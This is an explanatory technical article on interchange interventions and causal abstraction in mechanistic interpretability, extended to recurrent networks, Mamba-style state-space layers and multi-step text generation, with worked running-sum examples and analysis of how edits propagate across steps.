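# Interchange interventions on recurrent networks, state-space models and multi-step generation

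## What an interchange intervention is, and which models compute over time

An interchange intervention is an experiment on a trained neural network. The experimenter runs the network on one input, the base, and partway through replaces some of its internal values with the values that the same parts take on another input, the source. The network then finishes its run. If the output changes as a stated algorithm predicts, that is evidence that the replaced values play the role of one of the algorithm's variables. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to describe a network's internal workings as an understandable procedure. The textbook examples use networks that go from input to answer in one pass, but many networks process their input step by step, and applying the method to them takes more care.

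*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists "causal tracing" and "resample ablation" as other names for the operation, and calls the base the "destination". In one of its examples, the source is "The Louvre is in" and the base is "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter copies the output of one layer from the first run into the second and checks whether the model's prediction moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". The prompts differ only in the landmark, so a swap can reveal only the parts of the model that deal with the landmark. Setting the same activations to zero is a less specific test, because it also removes any other information they hold, such as the fact that the text is in English.

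### Causal models, and one swap worked out

The theory treats both the network and the algorithm as deterministic causal models. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines such a model as a set of variables, a range of possible values for each, and a mechanism for each, which is a function that computes the variable's value from the values of other variables. If the dependencies contain no loop, the input determines the values of all the other variables. An intervention replaces the mechanism of a chosen variable with a constant. In a neural network, the variables are the activations, and the weights determine the mechanisms. Experimenters can read and set every activation exactly, which nobody can do with the variables in a brain or an economy.

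Write $L(s)$ for the value at location $L$ when the network $N$ runs on the source $s$. The interchange intervention on the base $b$ is then

$$N_{L \leftarrow L(s)}(b),$$

the output of $N$ on $b$ with the value at $L$ fixed to $L(s)$.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) give a small example in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*. A network receives three digits $a$, $b$ and $c$ and outputs their sum. One hypothesis is that it computes $(a+b)+c$, storing the sum of the first two digits before adding the third. This algorithm is the high-level model, and its intermediate variable is $S = a+b$. On the base (1, 2, 3), $S$ is 3 and the output is 6. On the source (4, 5, 6), $S$ is 9. Setting $S$ to 9 in the base run of the algorithm gives 9 + 3 = 12, because $c$ is still 3. The experimenter then does the same to the network by recording the activations thought to hold $S$ while it processes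 (4, 5, 6), inserting them while it processes (1, 2, 3), and checking whether it outputs 12.

A single pair proves little, and this pair happens to show why. Each source digit exceeds its base counterpart by 3, so swapping the sum of *any* two digits gives 12. Changing the last source digit to 7 separates two of the candidates:

| What the swapped location holds | Output, source (4, 5, 6) | Output, source (4, 5, 7) |
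| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing that the output depends on | 6 | 6 |
| $a$ alone | 9 | 9 |
| $a+b$ | 12 | 12 |
| $b+c$ | 12 | 13 |
| $a+b+c$ | 15 | 16 |

The 2021 paper's criterion is therefore that the network and the algorithm agree for every ordered pair of base and source inputs. With digits from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 possible inputs and a million such pairs. The location that carries $c$ to the final addition must also pass the same kind of test. If every test succeeds, the high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network under that alignment (the assignment of high-level variables to places in the network).

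The general definition uses a function $\tau$ that translates network values into values of the high-level model $\mathcal{H}$. Causal abstraction holds when, for every input $x$ and every intervention $I \leftarrow i$ that has a high-level counterpart,

$$\tau\big(N_{I \leftarrow i}(x)\big) = \mathcal{H}_{\tau(I \leftarrow i)}\big(\tau(x)\big).$$

Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm. The network may have many connections that the algorithm lacks. In the addition example, the activations at the location for $a+b$ may correlate with $c$, as long as later layers don't use that correlation. This focus on what later layers use is the main difference from probing, which trains a separate classifier to read a quantity off the activations. Geiger and colleagues built a small network in which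 a probe finds information that, by construction, has no effect on the output.

Real networks seldom pass every test, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network's output is the one the high-level model predicts:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{\text{number of swaps with the predicted output}}{\text{number of swaps tried}}.$$

If base and source are always the same input, a swap changes nothing and IIA equals ordinary task accuracy. IIA therefore depends on the choice of pairs. If the algorithm predicts no change in the output for most pairs, a location that plays no part in the computation can still have a high IIA. On a task with two equally common answers, chance alone gives about 0.5.

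### Why the swap usually needs new coordinates

The addition example assumed that some set of neurons represents only $a+b$, which is usually false. One neuron often helps represent several variables, and one variable is often spread across many neurons, so swapping a single neuron transfers only part of each of several variables.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show the failure in a network with two hidden neurons that computes logical AND. Its inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1 for true and 0 for false. The hidden layer rotates them by 20 degrees:

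$$h_1 = 0.94\,x_1 - 0.34\,x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2,$$

and the network answers "true" when $h_1 + h_2 - 1.8$ is positive. It gets all four inputs right. Now take the base (0, 1) and the source (1, 1), and suppose that $h_1$ stands for the first input. The algorithm predicts that the swap turns the answer from false to true. But the source value of $h_1$ is 0.60, the base value of $h_2$ is 0.94, and 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 is −0.26, so the network still answers "false". Rotating the hidden vector back by 20 degrees recovers the two inputs as separate coordinates. Swapping the first of these and rotating forward again gives hidden values of 0.60 and 1.28. Their sum clears the threshold by 0.08, and the network answers "true", as predicted. The algorithm was there all along, in coordinates that no single neuron matched.

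Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method which that paper introduced, looks for such coordinates automatically. Let $h_b$ and $h_s$ be the hidden vectors in the base and source runs, $R$ a rotation matrix, and $P$ a matrix that keeps a chosen set of coordinates and sets the others to zero. The new hidden vector is

$$h' = R^{-1}\big[(I-P)\,R\,h_b + P\,R\,h_s\big].$$

The intervention rotates both vectors, takes the chosen coordinates from the source and the rest from the base, then undoes the rotation. Because these steps are linear, the formula is equivalent to $h' = h_b + R^{-1}PR\,(h_s - h_b)$, which adds to the base vector the part of the difference between the source and base vectors that lies in the chosen subspace. For a single variable, it is enough to learn the few directions that span this subspace, and *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) defines DAS this way.

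Gradient descent adjusts $R$ to make the network's output after each swap match the high-level model's prediction, while the network's weights and the high-level model stay fixed. The experimenter still has to choose the layer and the number of coordinates. The rotation is one kind of alignment map, an invertible function from a hidden vector to coordinates assigned to variables. Some later work uses alignment maps that are not rotations.

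An experiment by Geiger and colleagues shows how much this helps. They trained a feed-forward network to judge whether two pairs of objects match, meaning that both pairs contain equal objects or both contain unequal ones. For example, (A, A, B, B) is true and (A, B, C, C) is false. They then tested whether the network computes the two equalities separately before comparing them. In the first layer, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00, compared with 0.60 for a brute-force search over groups of neurons and 0.73 for the neuron-by-neuron alignment closest to the learned rotation. These are the best of three runs, scored on the pairs used to train the rotation, so the exact 1.00 deserves less weight than the gap between DAS and the other methods.

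Two other results in the same paper show the limits of a high IIA as evidence. On untrained networks that performed at chance, DAS failed when the hidden layer was small, but IIA rose once the layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input. An optimiser can find directions that steer the output if it has enough random structure to search. In a language model that judged whether one sentence entails another, DAS found a subspace with perfect IIA for the variable "this word entails that word", but further analysis split the subspace almost completely into the identities of the two words. The perfect IIA had not shown whether the model stored the relation or only the identities of the two words.

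Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025) found in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that DAS was the best of the methods they tried for locating causal variables in language models. Features from sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of directions without supervision, did no better than plain neurons. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports substantial further gains in a follow-up competition from methods with non-linear components.

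### Three kinds of computation over time

A recurrent network reads its input one item at a time and keeps a vector, the recurrent state, which it updates at each step:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t).$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at step $t$, $h_{t-1}$ is the state from the previous step, and $f$ is a learned function that is the same at every step. For example, a network could keep a running total with $h_t = h_{t-1} + x_t$. GRUs and LSTMs are recurrent networks in which learned gates control how much of the old state survives each update. The 2021 paper included an LSTM in a test on logical inference between sentences. The LSTM showed none of the hypothesised causal structure, while a transformer showed part of it. But the LSTM had also failed to learn the task, with 46 percent accuracy on new examples against 88 percent for the transformer. The comparison therefore doesn't show what a recurrent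 network does when it succeeds.

A state-space layer also carries a state forward, but the update is linear in the state:

$$s_t = A_t s_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t s_t + D_t x_t.$$

The matrix $A_t$ determines what the layer keeps of the old state, $B_t$ what it writes from the new input, and $C_t$ what it reads out into the output $y_t$. The term $D_t x_t$ is a path from the current input to the current output that bypasses the state, so swapping $s_t$ does not affect it. Older layers of this type use the same matrices at every step. *Sparse Mamba* (2024) gives the equations in that form but uses $x$ for the state and $u$ for the input, as is usual in control theory. In Mamba, a widely studied state-space language model, $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ depend on the current input, hence the subscripts.

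*Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) points out that the neural-network literature has come to reserve the term "state-space model" for linear recurrent layers, although any recurrent layer has a state and so could count as one. Only the recurrence within each layer is linear. Practical models stack many layers, with non-linear operations in between. Like GRUs and LSTMs, state-space layers have a memory of fixed size. The paper that introduced linear state-space layers, *Combining Recurrent, Convolutional, and Continuous-time Models with Linear State-Space Layers* (2021), describes the state as carrying the context of all earlier inputs, with an amount of computation per step that does not grow with the length of the sequence.

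The third case is a transformer that writes text. A transformer processes all positions of its input together, and each position can draw on earlier ones through attention. The steps over time come from running the network again and again. Each run, or forward pass, yields a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). If the model always takes the likeliest,

$$x_{t+1} = \arg\max_v \; p(v \mid x_1, \dots, x_t),$$

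and the program appends $x_{t+1}$ to the text before the next pass. If the program samples at random instead, the process is deterministic only for a given set of random draws. No fixed-size state has to hold the past, because each pass can consult the entire text so far. In practice the program stores intermediate results for earlier tokens in a key-value cache, which saves recomputing them and grows with the text.

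All three make the addition example ambiguous. Suppose the digits now arrive one at a time and the algorithm keeps a running total $T_t = T_{t-1} + x_t$, starting from zero. On the base (1, 2, 3) the totals are 1, 3 and 6, and on the source (4, 5, 6) they are 4, 9 and 15. Swapping the running total could now mean any of three experiments. A swap after the first digit predicts 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, a swap after the second predicts 12, as before, and a swap after the third predicts 15. Even for the second swap, the answer is 12 only if the algorithm goes on adding afterward. If the experimenter imposes the 9 again at the last step, the answer is 9. The kind of network also matters, because a recurrent network carries information about the first two digits only in its state, while a transformer can look back at the 1 and the 2 and may bypass the swapped total. A hypothesis about a variable that exists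 at every step therefore has to specify which step's copy the experimenter swaps and what should follow at every later step.

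## Treating a computation over time as one causal graph

An interchange intervention assumes that a variable has one value per run, but a recurrent state has a new one at every step. The remedy is to give each variable a separate copy for every step, which produces the unrolled graph. For a GRU that reads four items, the graph contains four hidden vectors with the mechanisms

$$h_1 = f(h_0, x_1), \quad h_2 = f(h_1, x_2), \quad h_3 = f(h_2, x_3), \quad h_4 = f(h_3, x_4).$$

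No arrow points back to an earlier step, so the graph has no loops. The four mechanisms are separate, even though they share one function $f$ and one set of weights. Intervening on $h_2$ replaces the second mechanism with a constant and leaves the other three unchanged, whereas changing a weight inside $f$ would alter all four.

Text generation unrolls in the same way. Each forward pass is one slice of the graph, and an extra arrow leads from the token it produces to the input of the next pass. If the program samples its tokens, the random draws are also inputs. The high-level model needs unrolling too, so the running total becomes $T_1, T_2, T_3, T_4$. The definitions of causal abstraction and IIA then apply unchanged to any finite run.

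### Loops, and inputs of any length

The general theory allows loops. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues define a model by its mechanisms alone and derive the graph from them. One variable is a parent of another if changing the first, with everything else fixed, can change what the second one's mechanism returns. A solution is an assignment of values that satisfies all the mechanisms. A model without loops has exactly one solution, but a model with loops may have none or several.

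Their example has two variables, a digit $X$ and a truth value $Y$, where $X$ is 6 if $Y$ is true and 0 if $Y$ is false. If $Y$ is true exactly when $X$ is at most 5, no assignment satisfies both rules, because a true $Y$ makes $X$ equal to 6, which makes $Y$ false, and a false $Y$ makes $X$ equal to 0, which makes $Y$ true. If $Y$ is instead true exactly when $X$ is above 5, two assignments satisfy both rules: 6 with true, and 0 with false. Geiger and colleagues define interchange interventions for models without loops because a loop can leave no source value to copy, as in the first case, or two candidates, as in the second.

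Unrolling removes the loop but fixes the number of steps, whereas a running sum works on inputs of any length. Geiger and colleagues show how to represent algorithms like this with infinitely many variables. Their example is bubble sort, which goes through a list repeatedly, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order, until nothing changes. Their model has an infinitely long row of variables for each pass, and a special value, ⊥, marks the variables that a given input does not need. For the list 3, 2, 1, the first row begins with 3, 2, 1, the next with 2, 1, 3, and all later rows with 1, 2, 3. Similarly, a single infinite chain $T_1, T_2, \dots$ can represent the running sum for inputs of every length, with ⊥ in every variable after the last digit.

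The same paper then simplifies the bubble-sort model in stages. Dropping the variables for single comparisons leaves only the partly sorted lists. Merging all the later copies of one position gives a variable whose value is a whole history, which for the first position is 2, 1, 1, 1 and so on. The merged model has loops, because the histories of the first and second positions depend on each other. Replacing each history with the value it settles on leaves a model that turns unsorted lists into sorted ones. All these models describe the same process, but after the merge no variable stands for "the first position after the second pass", so experimenters can't intervene on it. Testing how a value changes from step to step requires the unrolled model.

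### Separating sets

The unrolled graph also limits where in the network a variable such as $T_2$ can be. A separating set is a set of variables through which everything earlier must pass to affect anything later. The values that cross a cut between step $t$ and step $t+1$ form one such set.

For a one-layer GRU the list has a single entry. The equation for $h_{t+1}$ contains $h_t$ and the new input, and nothing else from the past. An LSTM needs two vectors. Hupkes (2020), in *Hierarchy and interpretability in neural models of language processing*, a doctoral thesis, gives its update as

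$$\tilde c_t = \tanh(W x_t + V h_{t-1} + b), \qquad c_t = i_t \circ \tilde c_t + f_t \circ c_{t-1}, \qquad h_t = o_t \circ \tanh(c_t).$$

Here $c_t$ is the memory cell, $\tilde c_t$ is the candidate for its new content, and ∘ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The network computes the input gate $i_t$, the forget gate $f_t$ and the output gate $o_t$ from $x_t$ and $h_{t-1}$, and their entries are between 0 and 1. The next step uses both $c_t$ and $h_t$, so replacing only $c_t$ does not transfer the source's past completely. If an experimenter replaces $c_t$ after step $t$ is complete, the base's $h_t$ still affects the next candidate and the next gates. If the experimenter replaces $c_t$ before the network computes $h_t$, the resulting $h_t$ combines the source's memory cell with the base's output gate.

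A Mamba layer carries forward its recurrent state and a buffer of the last few inputs, which it needs for its short convolution. In a transformer, each new pass reads the latest token and, at every layer, the stored keys and values of earlier tokens. The residual stream at the last position is not a separating set, because later passes can attend directly to the keys and values stored for earlier positions. Hybrid models mix recurrent and attention layers, so they carry both kinds of stored state.

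| Network | Separating set after step $t$ | Grows with the input? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GRU | hidden vector of every layer | no |
| LSTM | hidden vector and memory cell of every layer | no |
| Mamba | recurrent state and convolution buffer of every layer | no |
| Transformer | key-value cache of every layer, plus the latest token | yes |
| Hybrid | recurrent states and buffers of the recurrent layers, key-value caches of the attention layers, plus the latest token | yes |

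The latest token is the one the model has produced but not yet read. It belongs in the set for any network that continues its own output, including a GRU. When the text comes from outside the model, the next token is a new input.

It might seem that swapping a whole separating set would be the most thorough test, but it tests no particular algorithm. Write $S_t$ for the separating set and $F$ for the rest of the run, so that the output is $F(S_t, x_{t+1}, \dots, x_n)$. Swapping in the source's value at the same step gives

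$$F\big(S_t(s),\, b_{t+1}, \dots, b_n\big) = N(s_1, \dots, s_t,\, b_{t+1}, \dots, b_n).$$

The right-hand side is the network's ordinary output on a spliced input, which is the first $t$ items of the source followed by the remaining items of the base. The equation follows from the definition of a separating set, so it holds for any weights, even random ones. IIA then equals the network's accuracy on spliced inputs. Every algorithm that solves the task predicts the same results, whatever its intermediate variables.

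A full swap is still useful as a check on the experiment. If the output differs from the output on the spliced input, the code has a bug or the list of stores is incomplete. Evidence for an algorithm requires swapping only part of the separating set while the rest keeps its base values. For the running sum, that part might be a few directions in $h_t$ that hold the total, while the other directions keep whatever else the GRU stores about the base.

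### A running sum modulo 10

Suppose a network reads digits one at a time and, after each, outputs the last digit of the sum so far. For the base input 3, 4, 2, 5, the outputs are 3, 7, 9 and 4. The source input begins with 1, 7, so its output after two steps is 8. After step 2, the experimenter copies the part of the state that supposedly holds the total from the source run into the base run. If the network keeps a running sum, it then adds 2 to 8 and outputs 0, then adds 5 and outputs 5.

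Another algorithm could store the digits and add them all up again for each answer. It also computes a total at step 2, but uses it only for the answer at that step, so changing this total leaves the final answer at 4. A transformer could work like this, but a GRU could do so only if its hidden vector held the digits themselves, in directions that the swap did not change.

| Intervention | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
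| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3 | 7 | 9 | 4 |
| Total set to 8 at step 2, running sum | 3 | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| Total set to 8 at step 2, re-reading all digits | 3 | 8 | 9 | 4 |
| Total held at 8 from step 2, either algorithm | 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The last row shows a held intervention, which imposes the replacement again at every later step. In the unrolled graph, it is a joint intervention on $T_2$, $T_3$ and $T_4$. It tests whether the network reads its answers from the chosen location, but it cannot distinguish the two algorithms, because it overwrites each total before the answer depends on how the network computed it. The single-step intervention also tests whether the network updates the value there and carries it forward.

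A held intervention can impose the source's own value at each step instead of a constant. If the source is 1, 7, 6, 6, its totals from step 2 on are 8, 4 and 0, and the base run should then give the source's answers. Some variables should not change after they are set, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. For these, the single-step and held versions should produce the same output. If only the held version produces that output, either the edit fades over later steps or the network restores the old value from another copy.

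The single-step swap can fail to distinguish between algorithms too. An algorithm that adds the digits in pairs, as (3 + 4) + (2 + 5), also ends at 5 after the swap, because 8 + 7 is 15. It differs from the running sum only at step 3, because it never computes a total for the first three digits. A swap at that step can expose the difference. For example, setting $T_3$ to 1 should give 6 at the end if the network keeps a running sum.

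A recursive interchange intervention, as Geiger and colleagues call it, tests the link between two steps more directly by taking the source value from a run that already contains a swap. The experimenter sets the total to 8 at step 2, lets the network continue, and records the value at the location for $T_3$, which should now be 0. The experimenter then inserts only that value into a fresh run on the base, where the total at step 2 is back at 7. The answer is again 5 if the whole effect of the first swap passes through $T_3$, but it will often differ if part of the effect takes another route.

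Here too, the IIA depends on the choice of pairs. If the digits are random, base and source have the same total at step 2 in one pair out of ten, so swapping a location that has no effect on the output would still give an IIA of 10 percent on the final answer.

### One alignment for all steps, or one per step

The example assumed that the experimenter knew which directions held the total. In practice, an alignment map has to find them. A shared map uses the same rotation $R$ at every step, while a per-step map uses a separate rotation $R_t$ for each step. Using a shared map is the stronger claim, because an experimenter can fit it on short inputs and then test it on steps not used in the fitting. With per-step maps, the experimenter has to fit a new map at step 20 before testing anything there. Per-step maps also have more free parameters, which increases the risk, already seen with wide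 untrained networks, that the search succeeds even when there is no algorithm to find.

Sharing the weights of $f$ does not guarantee a shared encoding, because the state can track the time step and the network can encode the total differently at different steps. Early work on LSTMs found an encoding that changed between steps. English verbs agree with their subjects in number, as in "The boy near the cars greets", so a language model has to carry one binary variable from the subject to the verb. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) studied this in an LSTM with two layers of 650 units, using sentences with five words between subject and verb, including a noun of the opposite number three words after the subject. For each step from subject to verb, they trained a classifier to read the subject's number from the memory cell, then tested it on all the other steps.

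The classifiers trained at the subject and at the verb did poorly at other steps, while those trained on the words in between worked well on each other's steps. Giulianelli and colleagues inferred that the LSTM has at least two encodings of number: a short-lived "surface" encoding around the subject, and a "deep" one that lasts through the following words. If that is right, a shared map fitted to the middle of the sentence could miss the variable at the subject, even though the information is just as present there. Separate maps for each step could find it in both places, but their success would not show that the network turns the first encoding into the second. Showing that would require swapping the encoding at the subject and measuring the effect at a later step.

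The group did try an intervention at the subject. According to Hupkes, a member of the group, they stopped the LSTM right after the subject and used classifiers to predict its grammatical number from the hidden vectors and memory cells. They then adjusted those vectors slightly to reduce the classifiers' error, and let the LSTM read the rest of the sentence. The share of ordinary sentences in which the model preferred the correct verb form rose from 78.0 to 85.4 percent, a gain of 3 sentences out of 41. On nonsense sentences with the same grammar, it rose from 70.7 to 75.6 percent, a gain of 18 out of 369. More tellingly, the edit lasted, since classifiers at later steps also became more accurate, even those reading the gates, which the group had not edited.

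That was a single-step intervention on both of an LSTM's state vectors. It was not an interchange intervention, because classifiers rather than a source run determined the direction of the change, which was always towards the correct number. An interchange intervention with a plural source and a singular base would test a riskier prediction, that the model should come to prefer the plural verb, which is wrong for the base.

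A later study by Yair Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues, which the thesis also covers, looked for the mechanism in the same LSTM. They set each of its 1,300 units to zero in turn and found two that mattered far more than the rest. When a plural noun stood between a singular subject and its verb, accuracy fell from 87.2 to 54.2 percent without unit 988. In the reverse case, with a plural subject and a singular noun, it fell from 92.0 to 48.0 percent without unit 776. In both units, the input gate opens at the subject, and the forget gate clears the old content. The input gate then closes while the forget gate preserves the subject's grammatical number, so the number stays in the same memory cell across several steps. The output gate opens fully just before the verb, passing the number to the hidden vector.

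So a stable store can exist alongside a changing encoding, and a shared map may capture only the stable store. Removing either unit had little effect when the verb followed its subject directly, which suggests that the LSTM also represents number elsewhere. Swapping one unit's memory cell could leave the base's number in those other representations.

### Taking source and base values at different steps

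An experimenter can also take the source value at one step and insert it at another. All the copies $T_1, T_2, \dots$ have the same range of values, so if the network encodes them the same way, a total of 8 recorded after step 3 should work just as well when inserted after step 2.

Same-step swaps can miss a change of encoding that cross-step swaps reveal. For example, a network might store $u_t = T_t + t$ (modulo 10) in one fixed coordinate and keep the step number $t$ elsewhere. Its update, $u_t = u_{t-1} + x_t + 1$, is the same at every step, and it subtracts $t$ to give its answer. On the base 3, 4, 2, 5, the stored values are 4, 9, 2 and 8. A source total of 8 at step 2 is stored as 0. Copying that 0 into the base at step 2 gives stored values of 3 and 9 at steps 3 and 4, and subtracting the step numbers gives the predicted answers, 0 and 5. A source total of 8 at step 3, however, is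 stored as 1. Copying that 1 into the base at step 2 gives a final answer of 6 instead of 5, because the coordinate is correct at both steps but the same number in it represents a different total at each.

Such swaps have a precedent in work on images. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2022) trained networks so that interchange interventions had the effects a high-level model predicted. In one task, the network saw four handwritten digits in a grid, and the top-left digit determined which of the other three was the answer. In "typed" swaps, the source's value for one corner could replace the base's value for a different corner. The training grids left out certain digits in certain corners. On test grids designed to test those missing combinations, the network trained with typed swaps got 93.9 percent right, against 0.1 percent for one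 trained only with swaps between matching corners. Training can thus give a network a common code for variables of the same type. The result does not show that ordinary training does so, and it concerns corners of an image rather than steps in time.

A failed cross-step swap is also harder to interpret than a failed same-step swap, because the network may encode the total differently at the two steps, or the swapped directions may also carry information about position. In a transformer, the stored keys can depend on position, so moving cache entries from one step to another can change more than the intended variable.

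### What counts as agreement

When several outputs follow the swap, the experimenter has to decide which of them must match the high-level model. Geiger and colleagues leave this open in their general definition of approximate abstraction. It lets the experimenter choose a measure of similarity between the two models' results, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic that summarises the scores. IIA is the special case that averages a match-or-mismatch score.

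Scoring only the final output is simple, but it misses errors that cancel out and differences along the way, such as the one between the running sum and addition in pairs. Scoring each later output separately shows when the network begins to depart from the algorithm. If a network answers only at the end, the experimenter can get similar step-by-step scores by ending the input earlier, provided the network can handle inputs of different lengths. The strictest option is to count a swap as successful only if the whole continuation matches the algorithm's.

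These scores can differ widely for the same network. If agreement at each step is $p$ and errors are independent, the share of continuations that match at all $n$ steps is $p^n$. With $p = 0.98$ and $n = 20$, about 67 percent of continuations match at every step. For 98 percent of them to do so, the network would need about 99.9 percent agreement per step.

Errors in a recurrent computation are seldom independent, because one wrong total makes the following totals wrong too. If per-step agreement averages 98 percent over 20 steps, the share of fully correct runs can be anywhere from 60 to 98 percent, so it's worth reporting both numbers. The share is 60 percent if each failing run has exactly one wrong step, and 98 percent if the failing runs are wrong at every step.

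In one of the tasks in their 2022 training experiments, Geiger and colleagues had an LSTM produce a series of actions that would take an agent to a target in a grid world. They assigned half of the LSTM's initial hidden vector to the vertical distance from the target and the other half to the horizontal distance. The training objective compared individual actions, but in the evaluation a swap succeeded only if the entire action sequence was right. Their best model matched 75 percent of the sequences when the commands contained new combinations involving size, and 8 percent in a test of new sequence lengths. We cannot tell from exact match alone whether the failed sequences in the length test were wrong from the start or had a single wrong action near the end.

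Per-step scores can also be too high. Outputs before the swap match automatically and should not count. In generated text, many words would be the same whether or not the swapped variable had changed, so a swap that has no effect can still match most of the predicted continuation. The informative steps are those where the high-level model predicts a different output with the swap than without it. In the running-sum example, these are steps 2, 3 and 4. If the variable is the grammatical number of a subject, the verb may be the only such step.

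## How a change at one step reaches later steps

A swap can affect a later answer only if the steps in between carry the difference forward. In a general recurrent network, derivatives estimate how much of a small edit remains at a later step. For an edit to the state of a Mamba layer, the values from an ordinary run are enough to calculate this amount exactly.

### Recurrent networks with gates

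Suppose an experimenter adds a small vector $\delta_t$ to the recurrent state $h_t$ and leaves all inputs unchanged. One step later, the edited and unedited runs differ by

$$\delta_{t+1} = f(h_t + \delta_t, x_{t+1}) - f(h_t, x_{t+1}) \approx J_{t+1}\,\delta_t, \qquad J_{t+1} = \frac{\partial h_{t+1}}{\partial h_t}.$$

The matrix $J_{t+1}$, called the Jacobian, gives the change in each entry of the new state per unit of change in each entry of the old one. Repeating the argument for $k$ steps gives

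$$\delta_{t+k} \approx J_{t+k} \cdots J_{t+2}\, J_{t+1}\,\delta_t.$$

The same product of Jacobians determines how well gradient descent can train the network on long sequences. *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (2012) compares it to a product of ordinary numbers, which can shrink to zero or grow without limit. If no Jacobian stretches a vector by more than a factor of $\lambda$, then $k$ steps stretch it by at most $\lambda^k$. *On Vanishing Gradients, Over-Smoothing, and Over-Squashing in GNNs* (2025) gives $\lambda \approx 1$, known as the edge of chaos, as the condition that keeps gradients from vanishing or exploding.

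The bound says little about any particular edit, because the direction matters too. Suppose the Jacobian at every step is

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 1 \\ 0 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}.$$

After ten steps, an edit of (1, 0) has shrunk to 0.35 of its size, while an edit of (0, 1) has grown almost fourfold, though both eventually vanish. The effect on the output also depends on whether the output is sensitive to the direction in which the difference ends up.

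Gates let a network keep some differences for a long time. In *Gating creates slow modes and controls phase-space complexity in GRUs and LSTMs*, Can, Krishnamurthy and Schwab (2020) used random matrix theory to study these Jacobians. They found that the GRU's update gate and the LSTM's forget gate can create many slow modes, directions in which a difference fades slowly. The GRU's update gate can even bring the network to marginal stability, the border between differences fading and growing. These results describe what gates can do in networks with random weights, so they don't show which directions a particular trained network uses.

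The linear approximation can also fail for large edits in gated networks, because the gates depend on the state that the experimenter edits. Take a GRU with one unit and a candidate value that is always 0, so that $h_t = (1 - z_t)\,h_{t-1}$. Let the update gate be $z_t = \sigma(8h_{t-1} - 6)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the state in the base run is 0, the Jacobian is 0.998, so under the linear approximation an edit of any size would last almost unchanged. An edit of 0.1 does last. But interchange interventions often make changes as large as 1, and inserting a source value of 1 raises the gate to 0.88, so the state drops to 0.12 in a single step.

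The approximation can also fail in the opposite direction, because a saturated unit has a derivative of almost zero, but a large enough swap can still change its output. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026), a study of a simulated zebrafish brain, therefore averages the Jacobian over 11 states. A Jacobian near zero also does not show that a route is missing. *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation* (2026) points out that the Jacobian can be zero at steps where the input is only noise, even though the connections would carry a signal from those steps to the output.

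### An edit to a Mamba layer's state

In *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023), a layer updates its state by $s_t = A_t s_{t-1} + B_t x_t$. It computes a step size $\Delta_t$ from its current input $x_t$ and sets $A_t = \exp(\Delta_t A)$, where $A$ is a learned diagonal matrix fixed across steps. It also computes $B_t$ and the readout matrix $C_t$ from $x_t$. The matrices $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ do not depend on the state.

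Now fix the input tokens and edit the state of one layer at step $t$. The layers below do not change, because information only flows upward and forward in time. The edited layer's later inputs come from those lower layers, so they stay the same, and so do all its later matrices. Subtracting the unedited update from the edited one cancels the $B_t x_t$ terms, which leaves

$$\delta_{t+k} = A_{t+k} \cdots A_{t+2}\, A_{t+1}\,\delta_t.$$

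This holds exactly for an edit of any size. The output of the recurrence at that step changes by $C_{t+k}\,\delta_{t+k}$.

Since the matrices are diagonal, each entry of the state fades on its own, at a rate given by its retention factors. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) describes the factor in Mamba-2, the second version of the architecture, as a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the input. If it were constant, the following share of an edit would remain:

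| Retention per step | After 5 steps | After 20 steps | After 100 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 59% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 0.999 | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

In practice the factor varies from token to token, and one token can erase most of an edit. If the factor is 0.99 at 19 steps and 0.05 at one step, only 4 percent of the edit remains. Applying the average factor, 0.943, at all 20 steps would give 31 percent. Experimenters should therefore multiply the recorded factors instead of averaging them.

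Halloran, Gulati and Roysdon (2024), in *Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners*, proved a related result about small changes to both the state and the input of a Mamba or Mamba-2 layer. They bounded the maximal Lyapunov exponent, which is the long-run average growth rate per step:

$$\lambda_{\max} = \lim_{T\to\infty} \frac{1}{T}\log\left\lVert \prod_{t} \frac{\partial s_t}{\partial s_{t-1}} \right\rVert.$$

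Halloran and colleagues proved that a Mamba layer's largest Lyapunov exponent, the long-run exponential rate at which small differences grow, is never positive, so small differences do not grow exponentially inside a layer. The proof does not cover the whole stack of layers. A change in one layer's output changes the inputs to the layers above, which also changes those layers' step sizes and matrices. Higher layers therefore respond non-linearly and can amplify a difference that is shrinking in a lower layer. Halloran and colleagues also tested whole models by lowering the numerical precision, which adds a small error to every calculation. In two 16-bit formats, Mamba's accuracy on a test of general knowledge shifted by an average of 0.10 and 0.48 percentage points. Pythia, a family of transformers trained on the same text, had similar shifts of 0.13 and 0.41 points.

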